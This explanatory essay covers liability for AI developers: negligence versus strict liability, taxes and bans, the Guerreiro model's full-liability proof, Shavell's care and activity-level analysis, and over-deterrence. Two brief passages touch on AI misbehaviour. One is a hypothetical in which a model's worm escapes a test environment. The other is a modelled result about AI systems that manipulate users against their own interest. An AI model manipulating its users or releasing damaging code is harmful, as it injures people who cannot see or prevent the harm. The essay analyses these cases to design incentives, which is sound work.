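# Liability for AI developers: when unlimited liability is socially optimal, and why it is hard to enforce

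## What liability is meant to do

Liability for AI developers is the duty of a company that builds an AI system to pay for harm the system causes. In the United States and other common-law countries, this duty comes mainly from tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. Liability compensates victims for their losses, and it gives developers a reason to prevent accidents because they expect to pay for them. Economists who study AI regulation have concentrated on this preventive effect.

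In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) model a developer that decides how novel a system to build, whether to test it and whether to release it. They find that a developer who must pay for all the harm makes the same choices as a hypothetical planner who counts everyone's gains and losses. The difficulty is in making the developer pay. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, also ranks liability above taxes and bans in most of the cases he studies, but he concedes in a footnote that imposing it is "a relatively optimistic practical assumption" and gives this as one reason why bans are easier to impose. Governments may therefore resort to bans because liability, though better in theory, is too hard to apply.

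### Costs that fall on outsiders

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction between seller and buyer. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) describes an example, a car crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit an SUV on the shoulder, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV. Neither had any part in the sale of McGee's car or any say in Autopilot's design.

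Some externalities are much more diffuse. *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI* (Kellogg Insight, 2024), a business school's account of the Guerreiro model, cites the disruption of elections or financial markets as a large externality and a rise in student plagiarism as a small one.

AI products can also harm the customers who use them. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI, alleging that medical advice from its chatbot, ChatGPT, led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Customers, unlike bystanders, can refuse a dangerous product or insist on a lower price, which gives the seller some reason to prevent harm to them, but only if they can see the danger. Economists use the word "internality" for the harm people do to themselves when misinformation or weak self-control leads them to act against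 their own interest.

Internalising an externality means making the party that creates a risk bear its expected cost (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability), so that it takes that cost into account in its decisions. Suppose a developer is about to release a system that has a 10% chance of doing $100 million of damage to outsiders. A further round of safety testing would cost $3 million and cut the chance to 5%. Expected harm would fall from $10 million to $5 million, leaving society $2 million better off after the cost of testing. A developer that faces no liability skips the test because it would bear the cost while outsiders got the benefit, but one that must pay for all the harm it causes runs the test because doing so saves it $5 million in expected damages.

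### Paying after the harm

Liability in this sense is ex post, meaning that the duty to pay arises after harm has happened, usually through the courts. Ex ante regulation is a rule, tax, test or ban that applies before harm happens, such as a law requiring the developer above to run its 3 million dollar test before release.

Fines are hard to place in either category. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) lists them separately, as penalties for breaking a safety rule, which a regulator can levy even if the breach hurt nobody. Some legal scholars define "ex post" as after the company's conduct rather than after the harm, as *In Praise of Some Ex Post Regulation* (2016) does, and by that definition such a fine is ex post.

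Courts can hold a developer to either of two main standards. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused whether or not it took care. In a hypothetical case from van der Merwe and colleagues, researchers at an AI company test a new model's capabilities by asking it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. In a negligence suit, the machines' owners would have to show that the company was careless, for instance that it contained the test less securely than its competitors would have. In a strict liability suit, they would need to show only that the company's worm did the damage.

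American courts apply negligence by default. They reserve strict liability for special categories, including "abnormally dangerous" activities such as storing explosives in a populated area, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges are reluctant to add to these categories. Desai compares AI to explosives in *'Strict liability'*, a November 2026 article. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, instead defends negligence, arguing that it makes courts examine the people who build and manage AI systems, while strict liability would let engineers dissociate themselves from the harm.

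Either standard can lead the developer to make the right decision about the $3 million test. The table shows the developer's expected costs under each, assuming that courts learn the facts and treat skipping the test as careless.

| Expected cost, in millions of dollars | Developer skips the test | Developer runs the test |
|---|---|---|
| To society (test plus harm) | 10 | 8 |
| To the developer, with no liability | 0 | 3 |
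| To the developer, under negligence | 10 | 3 |
| To the developer, under strict liability | 10 | 8 |

The two standards differ in who bears the 5% chance of harm that remains after testing. Under negligence, a careful developer isn't liable for that harm, so the victims bear it. This affects whether the developer releases the system at all. Suppose the system is worth 7 million dollars to the developer, before any of these costs, and nothing to anyone else. Releasing it would be a mistake for society, because it costs 8 million even with the test. Under negligence, the developer releases it anyway and gains 4 million. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose 1 million, so it doesn't release the system. The Guerreiro model uses strict liability, under which the developer's payment depends only on the harm and not on how careful the developer was.

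A court that finds for the victim can award compensatory damages, which cover the loss, and sometimes also punitive damages, which punish the defendant and deter others. In the Key Largo case the jury awarded 19.5 million dollars in compensatory damages to Benavides's estate and 23.1 million to Angulo, and added 200 million in punitive damages. In the economic models the developer pays exactly the harm, which corresponds to compensatory damages. Punitive damages are useful in these models when many victims never collect. If only half of all harms led to a payment, the test in the example would save the developer 2.5 million dollars in expected damages, less than it costs, and the developer would skip it. Doubling the award in the cases that succeed restores the incentive. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, calls for strict liability and wider punitive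 damages in American law. He argues that the need to prove negligence and the tight limits on punitive awards give AI developers too little reason for caution.

### Taxes and bans

A Pigouvian tax, named after the English economist Arthur Pigou, equals the external harm of an activity. A government could charge the developer in the example 10 million dollars for releasing the system untested and 5 million for releasing it after the test. The developer would face the same expected cost as under strict liability and would again run the test. But it would pay the tax whether or not anything went wrong, and the government would have to estimate the odds of harm before release, whereas a court can measure the damage after it occurs.

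A ban controls risk without using prices. An adoption ban prohibits using or selling a technology, and a research ban prohibits working on it. The European Union's AI Act sorts applications into tiers by risk and forbids those in the top tier. Sergio Rebelo, one of the economists behind the Guerreiro model, told Kellogg Insight that this approach is attractive because "you just completely eliminate a class of risk". He also pointed out that a system the regulator classes as low-risk can still turn out very badly, particularly if it is very new.

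Whether a ban is right depends on the system's value. If the system in the example is worth 7 million dollars, a ban is correct, but a developer under strict liability would have held it back anyway. If it is worth 20 million, a ban costs society 12 million, the value of the system minus the 8 million in testing and expected harm. A regulator deciding on a ban has to know whether the value exceeds 8 million, while under full liability only the developer has to know this.

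### Three things called "limited liability"

In the economic models, unlimited liability means that the liable party actually pays for the whole harm, however large. "Limited liability" means any cap on that payment, and in ordinary speech the phrase refers to at least three different things.

The most familiar limit on liability is the protection that company law gives shareholders. If a company cannot pay its debts, its shareholders lose what they paid for their shares, but creditors generally cannot take their houses and savings. This protection does not reduce what a solvent company owes. A developer with 5 billion dollars in assets still pays a 100 million dollar judgment in full.

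A legislature can also cap liability by statute, and the cap applies to rich companies as well as poor ones. Florida limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court to throw out the Key Largo verdict or at least apply that limit, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Compensatory damages were 42.6 million dollars, so the limit would cut the punitive award from 200 million to about 128 million. The attorneys general argued that excessive punitive awards hold back useful innovation.

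A company's ability to pay also limits how much victims can collect. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. No statute sets this limit, and it changes with the company's finances. Because shareholders are protected from the company's debts, victims cannot collect the shortfall from them.

A ceiling on liability, whatever its source, can remove the incentive to take care. If the developer in the example can never pay more than 40 million dollars, the test saves it only 2 million in expected damages, which is less than the test costs, so it skips the test. Any ceiling below 60 million has the same effect.

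Economic models also cap liability. Guerreiro and colleagues cap the developer's payment in each period at its revenue in that period. Gans caps it at the surplus the technology generates, including both the gains of the firms that adopt it and the profits of those that supply it. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the cap is an obstacle, and the remedy is liability plus mandatory beta testing (release to a small group of users to learn what harm the system does). This combination comes close to the ideal despite the cap. Rebelo told Kellogg Insight that "a combination of beta testing and limited liability" gives an optimal solution, which can be misread as making the cap part of the remedy.

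### Enacting a rule and enforcing it

A legislature enacts a liability rule once, but someone has to enforce it in every case by making a particular developer pay for a particular harm.

In October 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Even if Congress passed the bill, a developer would owe nothing until a victim had sued and either won or settled.

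Enforcement can also proceed without a new statute, because the general duty to take reasonable care already covers AI companies. A week after Trahan's proposal, eight state attorneys general, including those of Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had already sued OpenAI by June, and the chatbot firm Character.AI had settled claims against it (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*).

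Collecting damages can take years after a suit is filed, even when the car, driver and manufacturer are all known. The Key Largo crash happened in April 2019, the jury reached its verdict in August 2025, the trial judge upheld it in February 2026, and the parties were still arguing on appeal in July 2026.

### Who could pay

Several parties could in principle pay for harm from an AI system: the developer that built the model, the deployer that put it into a product or service, and the user who gave it instructions. One company may fill two of these roles, as Google does when it builds the AI that summarises its search results and serves those summaries to the public. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*).

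Courts can also divide the blame. The Key Largo jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes the result as a warning to Tesla that blaming the driver may not persuade juries. In Gans's model, suppliers and adopters of a technology are liable together, but he acknowledges that actual tort law might reach only one of them, which would leave less money to pay for the harm.

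Dividing liability makes sense when more than one party can prevent the accident. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh studied who should pay when a model states falsehoods as fact. They found that making the operator liable can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor the system, and that the best arrangement may change as the technology develops.

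The case for starting with the developer is that it decides how capable a system to build, how long to test it and when to release it, which are the decisions the economic models are about. Deployers and users mostly receive a finished system, and few of them can find out what the developer learned in testing. A user who releases a computer worm could seldom pay for the damage, while a large developer could pay for much of it. But the worst harms that people fear from AI would exceed even a large developer's assets.

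## The argument for unlimited liability

The January 2024 version of the paper by Guerreiro and colleagues contains a short proof that full liability aligns the developer's choices with society's. The proof assumes that the developer can pay for damage of any size, and its steps rely on other assumptions as well.

### One release decision

In the model, a single developer sells licences for an AI algorithm to a population of N identical households. The developer chooses how novel to make the algorithm, whether to test it on a small group first, and how many households can buy it. The number of users is written as μ.

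Each user gets a benefit of uμ from the algorithm, where μ is the number of users and u is larger for more novel algorithms. The benefit grows as more people use the algorithm, as with a messaging service. The developer is a monopolist and charges each user the full benefit, so its revenue is uμ².

The algorithm also harms everyone, whether or not they use it. Each person suffers a loss of φ²μ², where φ (phi) measures how harmful the algorithm is. One household's purchase adds almost nothing to this loss, so households ignore the loss when they decide whether to buy. The developer suffers the same loss and takes it into account, but does not account for the losses of the N households.

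An unregulated developer therefore gains (u − φ²)μ² from releasing the algorithm, and releases it whenever φ² is at most u. Society gains less because the release also harms all N households. Users pay the full value of what they get, so the developer's revenue already includes their benefit. Subtracting the households' losses of Nφ²μ² leaves society with a gain of [u − (N+1)φ²]μ², so release is good for society only when φ² is at most u/(N+1).

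Now suppose the developer pays Nφ²μ², the total harm to households. The table shows the calculation per unit of μ², with 99 households, u = 100 and φ² = 4.

| Per unit of μ² | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Licence revenue | u | 100 |
| Harm to the developer itself | −φ² | −4 |
| **Unregulated developer's gain** | u − φ² | 96 |
| Liability payment (the harm to households) | −Nφ² | −396 |
| **Fully liable developer's gain** | u − (N+1)φ² | −300 |
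| **Society's gain** | u − (N+1)φ² | −300 |

The unregulated developer releases the algorithm because it gains 96, although the households lose 396. The fully liable developer would lose 300, the same as society, so it withdraws the algorithm. In this example society can tolerate a φ² of up to 1, while the unregulated developer tolerates up to 100. With a million households, the developer would tolerate about a million times as much harm as society would.

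The argument doesn't depend on the squares in the formulas. The developer's calculation leaves out one thing that society counts, the harm to households, and the liability payment adds it. In their 2026 version, Guerreiro and colleagues make each person's loss proportional to the number of users instead, and the payment still works as long as the developer and society agree about the risk.

### Testing and novelty

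So far everyone has known how harmful the algorithm is. In the full model, people know only the expected value of φ² when the developer starts work. This expected value, σ² (sigma squared), rises with novelty.

In the first of two periods, the developer builds the algorithm and either sells it to everyone or tests it on a tiny group of users. Either choice reveals φ² by the second period, when the developer decides whether to sell the algorithm or withdraw it. A developer that tests gives up a period of sales.

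A fully liable developer's expected gain over both periods is:

(1 − β)[u − (N+1)σ²]μ₁² + β × E{[u − (N+1)φ²]μ₂²} − f

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the numbers of users in the two periods, β is the weight on the second period, E is the average over the possible values of φ², and f is the cost of development, which rises with novelty. The whole expression is also society's expected gain, apart from the households' fixed income, which the developer's choices don't affect. A developer that maximises it will therefore choose the socially best novelty, testing and release. Guerreiro and colleagues state this as Proposition 7.

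To see the effect on testing, suppose the algorithm in the example has a 99% chance of being harmless and a 1% chance of being very harmful (φ² = 400), so the average φ² is again 4. An unregulated developer expects to gain 96 per unit of μ² by selling to everyone immediately, so it skips the test. If the algorithm turns out to be harmful, the developer will withdraw it, because its own loss of 400 exceeds its revenue of 100, but the population will already have been exposed for a whole period. A fully liable developer expects to lose 300 by selling untested, so it runs the test first and has a 99% chance of going on to sell a harmless product in the second period.

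If testing is impossible, an unregulated developer always builds something more novel than society would want, because it bears only a small part of the added risk. If testing is possible, it may build something less novel than society would want. In a numerical example from Guerreiro and colleagues, the unregulated developer chooses a novelty of 0.6 and releases the algorithm untested. A planner who had to release without testing would choose only 0.16, but one who can test chooses 10.7, because it will drop the algorithm if the test goes badly.

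In this example, a fully liable developer would make the planner's choice and build something far more novel than it would with no liability. In the model, liability can push a developer toward more ambitious systems that it tests before release. It holds back innovation, as opponents often say it does, when the developer would otherwise take too much risk.

### Why a ceiling or an approval rule falls short

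A government could instead cap novelty. Guerreiro and colleagues compare this to the European Union's ban on AI applications in its highest risk tier. In their model, if testing is impossible, a cap set at the socially best level of novelty achieves exactly that level, because the developer wants to exceed it and so builds right up to the cap.

When the developer can test before release, the ceiling no longer works, because it doesn't make the developer test. In the numerical example, a ceiling of 10.7 would have no effect on a developer that wants to build at 0.6 and release immediately. A ceiling of 0.16 would make untested release safer, but it would rule out the much better option of building at 10.7 and testing.

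Suppose a regulator decides whether the developer must test and approves wide release only if the benefits exceed the harm. This corrects the testing and release decisions, but the developer still chooses what to build. With 99 households as before, it can build either of two algorithms at the same cost. The modest one has u = 100 and φ² = 0.5, and the bold one has u = 105 and φ² = 0.9. The regulator would approve either, because their φ² values are below the limits of 1 and 1.05, respectively. Society would gain 50 from the modest algorithm and 15 from the bold one. The developer would gain 99.5 from the modest algorithm and 104.1 from the bold one, so it builds the bold one.

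In general, a developer under an approval rule chooses too much novelty if the expected harm from approved algorithms rises with novelty (Proposition 6 in the paper). This condition fails in the example with a novelty of 10.7, where only harmless algorithms survive the test. The developer then has no harm from approved algorithms to ignore, so forcing it to test is enough to make it choose 10.7. Approval falls short because approved systems still do some harm, so liability adds little when that harm is very small.

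Another drawback of approval, as with bans, is that the regulator has to know how valuable the algorithm is. Under full liability, the regulator doesn't need to know this or require testing. In the model, adding a testing requirement to full liability can make things worse, because it delays systems that are safe enough to release immediately.

### Care and the amount of activity

Economists reached a similar conclusion about accidents in general long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) distinguishes how carefully people carry out an activity from how much of it they do, since both determine how much harm they cause. A driver, for example, can reduce the risk of an accident by driving more carefully or by driving fewer miles.

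Suppose careful driving costs a driver 3 dollars a trip in lost time and cuts the expected harm to pedestrians from 20 dollars to 5. A careful trip then costs society 8 dollars, and only trips worth more than that should take place. Under strict liability the driver expects to bear the full 8 dollars, so he drives only when the trip is worth more. Under negligence he also drives carefully, but like the careful developer in the earlier example, he owes nothing for the remaining harm. A trip costs him only 3 dollars, so he will take one worth 4 dollars, at a net loss to society of 4 dollars.

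Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, puts this in symbols. Let z be the number of trips, b(z) the driver's benefit from them, x the cost of care per trip and p(x)h the expected harm per trip. It is socially optimal for the driver to stop when the benefit of one more trip, b′(z), has fallen to x + p(x)h. He stops there under strict liability, but under negligence he continues until b′(z) has fallen to x. The excess driving matters more when the activity does more harm even when people are careful, which means p(x)h is larger.

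The same problem affects businesses that sell to the public. In Shavell's example of a taxi firm, careful drivers have no accident costs to pass on under negligence, so fares are too low and people take too many taxis. Strict liability raises the fare by the expected harm to pedestrians, and demand falls.

Courts could in principle treat excessive driving as carelessness, but they would have to decide how many miles each person ought to drive, and Shavell doubts that they are competent to do so. Courts could partly compensate by demanding more care than would otherwise be worthwhile, which would make driving less attractive, but the result would still be worse than under strict liability.

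He adds that the same problem arises with anything else the standard of care leaves out, such as how much a firm spends on research into safety technology. This applies strongly to AI. A court can ask whether a developer ran the tests its competitors run, but would find it much harder to decide that the developer should have built a less novel model, sold it to fewer people or spent twice as much on safety research. Under strict liability the court doesn't have to decide any of this, because a developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes weighs these choices itself.

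Strict liability also protects customers who misjudge a product's dangers. Shavell considers restaurants that can give their customers food poisoning. Under negligence, customers who underestimate the risk remaining at a careful restaurant eat out too often. Under strict liability, the price of the meal includes the expected harm, so customers buy the right number of meals even if they know nothing about the risk. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues find a similar result for AI systems that manipulate their users into acting against their own interest. An unregulated developer never tests such a system for this harm and never withdraws it, because the users don't notice the harm and the developer doesn't suffer it. Full liability leads the developer to make the socially best choices.

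American courts generally apply strict liability to an activity only if it is uncommon as well as dangerous. Shavell (2018) objects to the requirement that it be uncommon in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. An AI system that much of the population used every day would have trouble meeting that requirement, however dangerous it was.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence over strict liability for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. One of his reasons is that negligence takes more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to outsiders. A strictly liable developer pays for all the harm, and if it receives only part of the benefit, it may hold back systems that society would want.

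### When victims and deployers can also prevent harm

In the Guerreiro model, only the developer can prevent or reduce the harm, but in practice other people often can too. In the earlier example of the escaped computer worm, the owners of the damaged machines might have avoided the damage by installing security updates.

If a developer compensates victims in full for every loss, the victims have no financial reason to protect themselves. The usual legal remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, under which careless victims can't collect. This gives victims a reason to take care, but not to expose themselves to the risk less often. In Shavell's example, pedestrians look before they cross the road because they would otherwise lose their compensation, but they walk too many miles in traffic because drivers pay for the accidents that still happen. Under a negligence rule, drivers travel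 too many miles instead.

Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the size of the loss and the care each side took can lead both the driver and the pedestrian to choose the right number of trips. Each will do so only if he bears the whole cost of each accident, and a payment from one to the other can't leave both with the full cost. A court therefore has to choose whose activity it is more important to limit. For a dangerous technology whose victims are going about their ordinary lives, this points to strict liability. Shavell thinks this helps explain why the law already uses strict liability for wild animals and unusually hazardous activities.

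The problem can be avoided if the injurer pays the state for the harm and the victims bear their own losses, because both sides then face the full cost. The Guerreiro result would still hold, since its proof requires only that the developer pays, whoever receives the money. But the victims would get no compensation.

Customers who own a product can also affect the risk by how often they use it. Shavell's example is a power lawn mower. Under strict liability, the price of the mower includes the expected harm, so people buy the right number of mowers. But once they own one, they have no reason to mow less often. An AI subscription with unlimited use is similar. Under negligence, customers who understand the risk limit their use because they bear the remaining losses. If they misunderstand the risk, none of the rules Shavell considers gives the best outcome.

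The conflict is sharper when a professional stands between the AI and the victim. In De Chiara and colleagues' model of false statements by AI, a doctor asks an AI system whether to go ahead with a risky treatment. The doctor can check the answer at a cost, and the check catches some errors. The developer can spend money to make the system more accurate, but the doctor can't see how much it spends.

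If the doctor is liable, she checks the AI's answers and chooses treatments exactly as society would want. But the developer then spends nothing on accuracy, because it doesn't pay for the errors and can't charge more for an improvement that customers can't see.

Making the developer liable leads it to invest but distorts the doctor's incentives. If she cares little about her reputation, she checks the AI's answers too little and goes ahead with too many risky treatments, because the developer will pay if things go wrong. If she cares a great deal about it, she may become too cautious. Because she knows she won't check the AI's answer and fears for her reputation if it is wrong, she chooses the safe treatment even when the risky one would be worth trying after a check.

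The doctor's checks also weaken the developer's incentive to invest. Suppose the treatment would harm 60% of patients, and the harm to each is valued at 1 million dollars. In the model, an erring system recommends the treatment half the time, so each additional percentage point of accuracy saves a liable developer 3,000 dollars in expected damages per patient. If the doctor checks and catches 80% of the errors, each point saves the developer only 600 dollars.

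Because of these trade-offs, De Chiara and colleagues favour operator liability only where checking is essential, and developer liability once the technology is accurate enough to be used without checks. They also consider making the doctor liable if she did not check and the developer liable otherwise. This rule works much like contributory negligence and leaves even fewer cases in which the doctor should be liable whether or not she checked, but courts would have to be able to establish whether she did.

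The case for putting all the liability on the developer is strongest when nobody else can do much to prevent the harm. Bystanders can do little to prevent a large cyberattack or a disrupted election, but a doctor or lawyer can read the AI's answer before acting on it.

### What the argument assumes

Even when the developer is the only one who can prevent the harm, Proposition 7 depends on six premises.

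- **All the harm is measured and paid for.** The payment has to equal the losses of every household, including small losses that nobody would sue over. Guerreiro and colleagues call working out how to measure them an "arduous task". Some losses can't be made good with money at all. Shavell notes that customers' ignorance does matter again, even under strict liability, if the food can kill them.

- **The victims always find the party responsible.** In the model the bill arrives automatically, but in practice someone has to trace the harm to a particular system. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, points out that developers can design the very records on which their future liability will depend. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of being sued discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A developer in the Guerreiro model loses nothing by learning about the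 harm, since it will pay for it anyway. A real developer might reasonably fear that its own test results would help a victim to prove a case that would otherwise fail. National borders are another obstacle. If the harm stays within each country, national governments can each charge developers for their own share, but harm that crosses borders generally requires them to cooperate.

- **The developer can pay.** Chen and Hua, who study AI products that can injure third parties, take it that extreme risks make full liability impractical. Even the revenue cap in the Guerreiro model is enough to break the result.

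- **Someone survives to collect.** A disaster that destroyed the courts, or killed everyone, would never lead to a payment. A developer weighing that possibility in advance would count its own loss and nobody else's, just as it would with no liability.

- **The developer shares society's beliefs about the risk.** It acts on the damages it expects, which may be wrong. If the developer in the first example believed that φ² was 0.5 when it was really 4, it would expect to gain 50 after paying all damages. It would release the algorithm, and society would lose 300. The 2025 and 2026 versions of the paper are largely about this problem.

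- **The developer captures the benefits.** Charging each user the full value of the algorithm makes the developer's revenue equal to society's benefit. If the developer received only 60 of the 100, it would hold back an algorithm with a φ² of 0.8, although releasing it would leave society 20 better off.

The result still roughly holds if one of these premises fails slightly. Suppose that courts make the developer pay for only half of any harm to households. The developer in the example will now release algorithms with a φ² of up to about 2, when the limit should be 1. It will still withdraw the algorithm with a φ² of 4, and would do so as long as courts collected more than about 24% of the harm. Underpayment of this sort mainly leads the developer to release systems that do somewhat more harm than good, while it still holds back the worst ones. A cap on the total payment mainly leads to mistakes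 about the most harmful systems, because it reduces the payment most for the largest disasters.

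## Benefits the developer does not capture

The proof that full liability gives the best outcome assumes that the developer collects all the benefit of its system. Real developers collect less. Suppose a system brings benefits of 100 million dollars, of which its developer captures 40 million, and its expected harm to outsiders is 60 million. Society gains 40 million if the developer releases the system. Under full liability, however, the developer would lose 20 million by releasing it, and so would withhold it. Economists call this over-deterrence: liability discourages activities that do more good than harm.

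Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, also find that full liability is optimal when firms capture all the benefits of their activity. But they show that litigation can keep useful products off the market when firms capture only some of those benefits. They define uncaptured benefits broadly. When a firm hires someone off welfare, for instance, the government needs to raise less in taxes. By the same reasoning, an AI system that put people out of work would impose a cost that its developer doesn't bear.

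### Who receives the rest

Much of the missing 60 million may go to customers. A developer that charges everyone the same price can't collect the full value from those who would have paid more, and competition pushes the price down. Other benefits go to people who never buy from the developer, such as patients cured by a drug that a laboratory found with the system's help. Open-weight developers publish their models for anyone to download and run, so they may capture very little of the benefit.

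Over-deterrence depends on who gets the benefit. If competition keeps the price low and every competitor faces the same liability, they can all charge more. *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (Viscusi, 2012) describes competitive firms passing on the full cost of safer products in the same way. Customers who value the system at far more than its price will mostly pay the increase. But a developer can't charge people who aren't its customers, and a developer that gives its model away has no price to raise.

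Medical devices show roughly how small a developer's share of the benefit can be. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, estimated the value lost when companies developed fewer new implants of four common types, including pacemakers and artificial hips. Of the 11.9 billion dollars lost each year, manufacturers would have received 1.2 billion, and patients, doctors and hospitals nearly all the rest. If a manufacturer captures a tenth of a device's value and can't raise its price, full liability leads it to withhold the device whenever the expected harm exceeds that tenth.

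### Three ways to correct the problem

A government could reward the uncaptured benefit separately, use negligence instead of strict liability, or make the developer pay for less than the full harm. The table compares these remedies for two systems, A and B. Each has benefits of 100 million dollars, of which the developer captures 40 million, and each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The disaster would cost 6 billion dollars with A and 15 billion with B, so expected harm is 60 million for A and 150 million for B. The developer should therefore release A and withhold B.

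| Rule | Developer's gain from releasing A, in millions | Developer's gain from releasing B, in millions | What the court or government has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 40 | 40 | Nothing |
| Full liability | −20 | −110 | The harm |
| Full liability plus a reward of 60 million | 40 | −50 | The harm and the uncaptured benefit |
| Negligence, judging only the precautions | 40 | 40 | Which precautions were reasonable |
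| Negligence, judging the release as well | 40 | −110 | All the benefits and risks, as they stood before release |
| Liability for 40% of the harm | 16 | −20 | The harm and the developer's share of the benefit |
| Liability capped at 3 billion dollars | 10 | 10 | The harm, and enough about future systems to choose a cap |
| **Society's gain** | 40 | −50 | |

Rewarding the developer for benefits it does not capture makes its gain equal society's again, so it has the right incentives to test the system as well as to release it. *Operational Agency* (2026) similarly defends AI liability against the charge that it chills innovation, and favours targeted policies to ease the burden on small firms and open-source projects.

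The reward has to depend on release, however. A developer would receive a general research grant whether or not it released system A, so releasing it would still cost the developer 20 million. The reward also has to reflect what the system is worth to others. If the government paid 60 million for any release, a developer could release a useless system with an expected harm of 50 million and expect to gain 10 million.

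Funding rewards through taxes also costs the economy money. Schwartzstein and Shleifer rule out rewards in their model and cite research suggesting that raising a dollar in tax costs the economy about 25 cents. At that rate, a reward of 60 million would cost society 15 million and reduce its gain from system A to 25 million.

Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing, so it releases system A. It also releases system B, unless the court treats the release itself as careless, which requires weighing all the benefits against the odds of disaster at the time of release. American courts already do something like this for faulty product designs. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, influential guidance for judges moved design defects to a "risk-utility" test in 1998.

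Experiments that Viscusi describes suggest that courts would find this especially hard with a new technology. He asked state judges to choose, on a company's behalf, between two drugs used in medical scans. The old drug killed one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was one in 150,000, but the true figure could have been anywhere from zero to one in 50,000. Although the new drug was safer on average, 57% of the judges preferred to market the old one. In another experiment, mock jurors who considered a railway's risky decision in advance approved of it, but others who learned that an accident had followed called it reckless and awarded punitive damages.

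Courts' mistakes about liability matter most when the developer captures little of a system's benefit. Suppose courts wrongly hold a careful developer responsible for a quarter of the harm from system A. The developer expects to pay 15 million and still releases the system, because it captures 40 million of the benefit. If it captured only 10 million, it would withhold the system. Schwartzstein and Shleifer therefore propose that a regulator decide in advance which firms need extra precautions. They would exempt firms that comply with the regulator's requirements from liability if the activity is so valuable that even careless firms do more good than harm. Otherwise, compliant firms would pay reduced damages.

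**Reducing liability.** Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, recommend less than full liability for firms that don't capture all the benefit. If the developer captures 40% of the benefit and pays for 40% of the harm, its gain is 40% of society's, so it releases A and withholds B. But it still pays the full cost of testing. Suppose a 6 million test would cut the expected harm from system A by 10 million. Society would be 4 million better off after paying for the test. The developer would spend 6 million to save 4 million in damages, so it skips the test. Henry and colleagues find that a firm in this position experiments too little and goes to market too early.

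Scaling liability to the developer's share of the benefit works badly for an open-weight developer that captures only 5%. Its victims would recover 5% of their losses, and it would skip any test that prevented less than 20 dollars of harm for each dollar spent. Weak enforcement can also reduce liability unintentionally. If victims of system A already collect only 40% of their losses, its developer has the right incentive to release it, and a legislature that reduced liability further would encourage the release of harmful systems.

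A cap is a cruder way to reduce liability because it cuts the payment most for the largest disasters. With a cap of $3 billion, the developer expects to pay $30 million for either system, so it releases both.

### What happens to innovation when liability rises

Higher liability makes new products more expensive to sell, but it also gives companies a reason to invent safer ones. Viscusi and Moore compared what large American firms spent on liability insurance in the 1980s with what they spent on research. When liability costs were low or moderate, firms with higher costs did more research and introduced more new products. At very high costs, the relationship reversed. At the average level, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%.

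Viscusi acknowledges that cause and effect are hard to separate here, because innovative companies may attract more lawsuits. He reports that liability costs are higher in industries where technology changes quickly. Changes in the law give somewhat better evidence. Galasso and Luo found in earlier work that when American states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, patenting of medical devices fell. One explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits want devices that reduce the risk of injury, so protecting doctors shrinks the market for those devices.

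Galasso and Luo's study of implants found the opposite effect. In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost more than 40 million dollars. Its total revenue from the implants had been a few thousand dollars. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants.

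Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out the jaw and breast implants at the centre of the litigation. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. It also fell relative to implant patenting by foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials outside the United States. Patenting of the materials themselves did not fall, even at DuPont.

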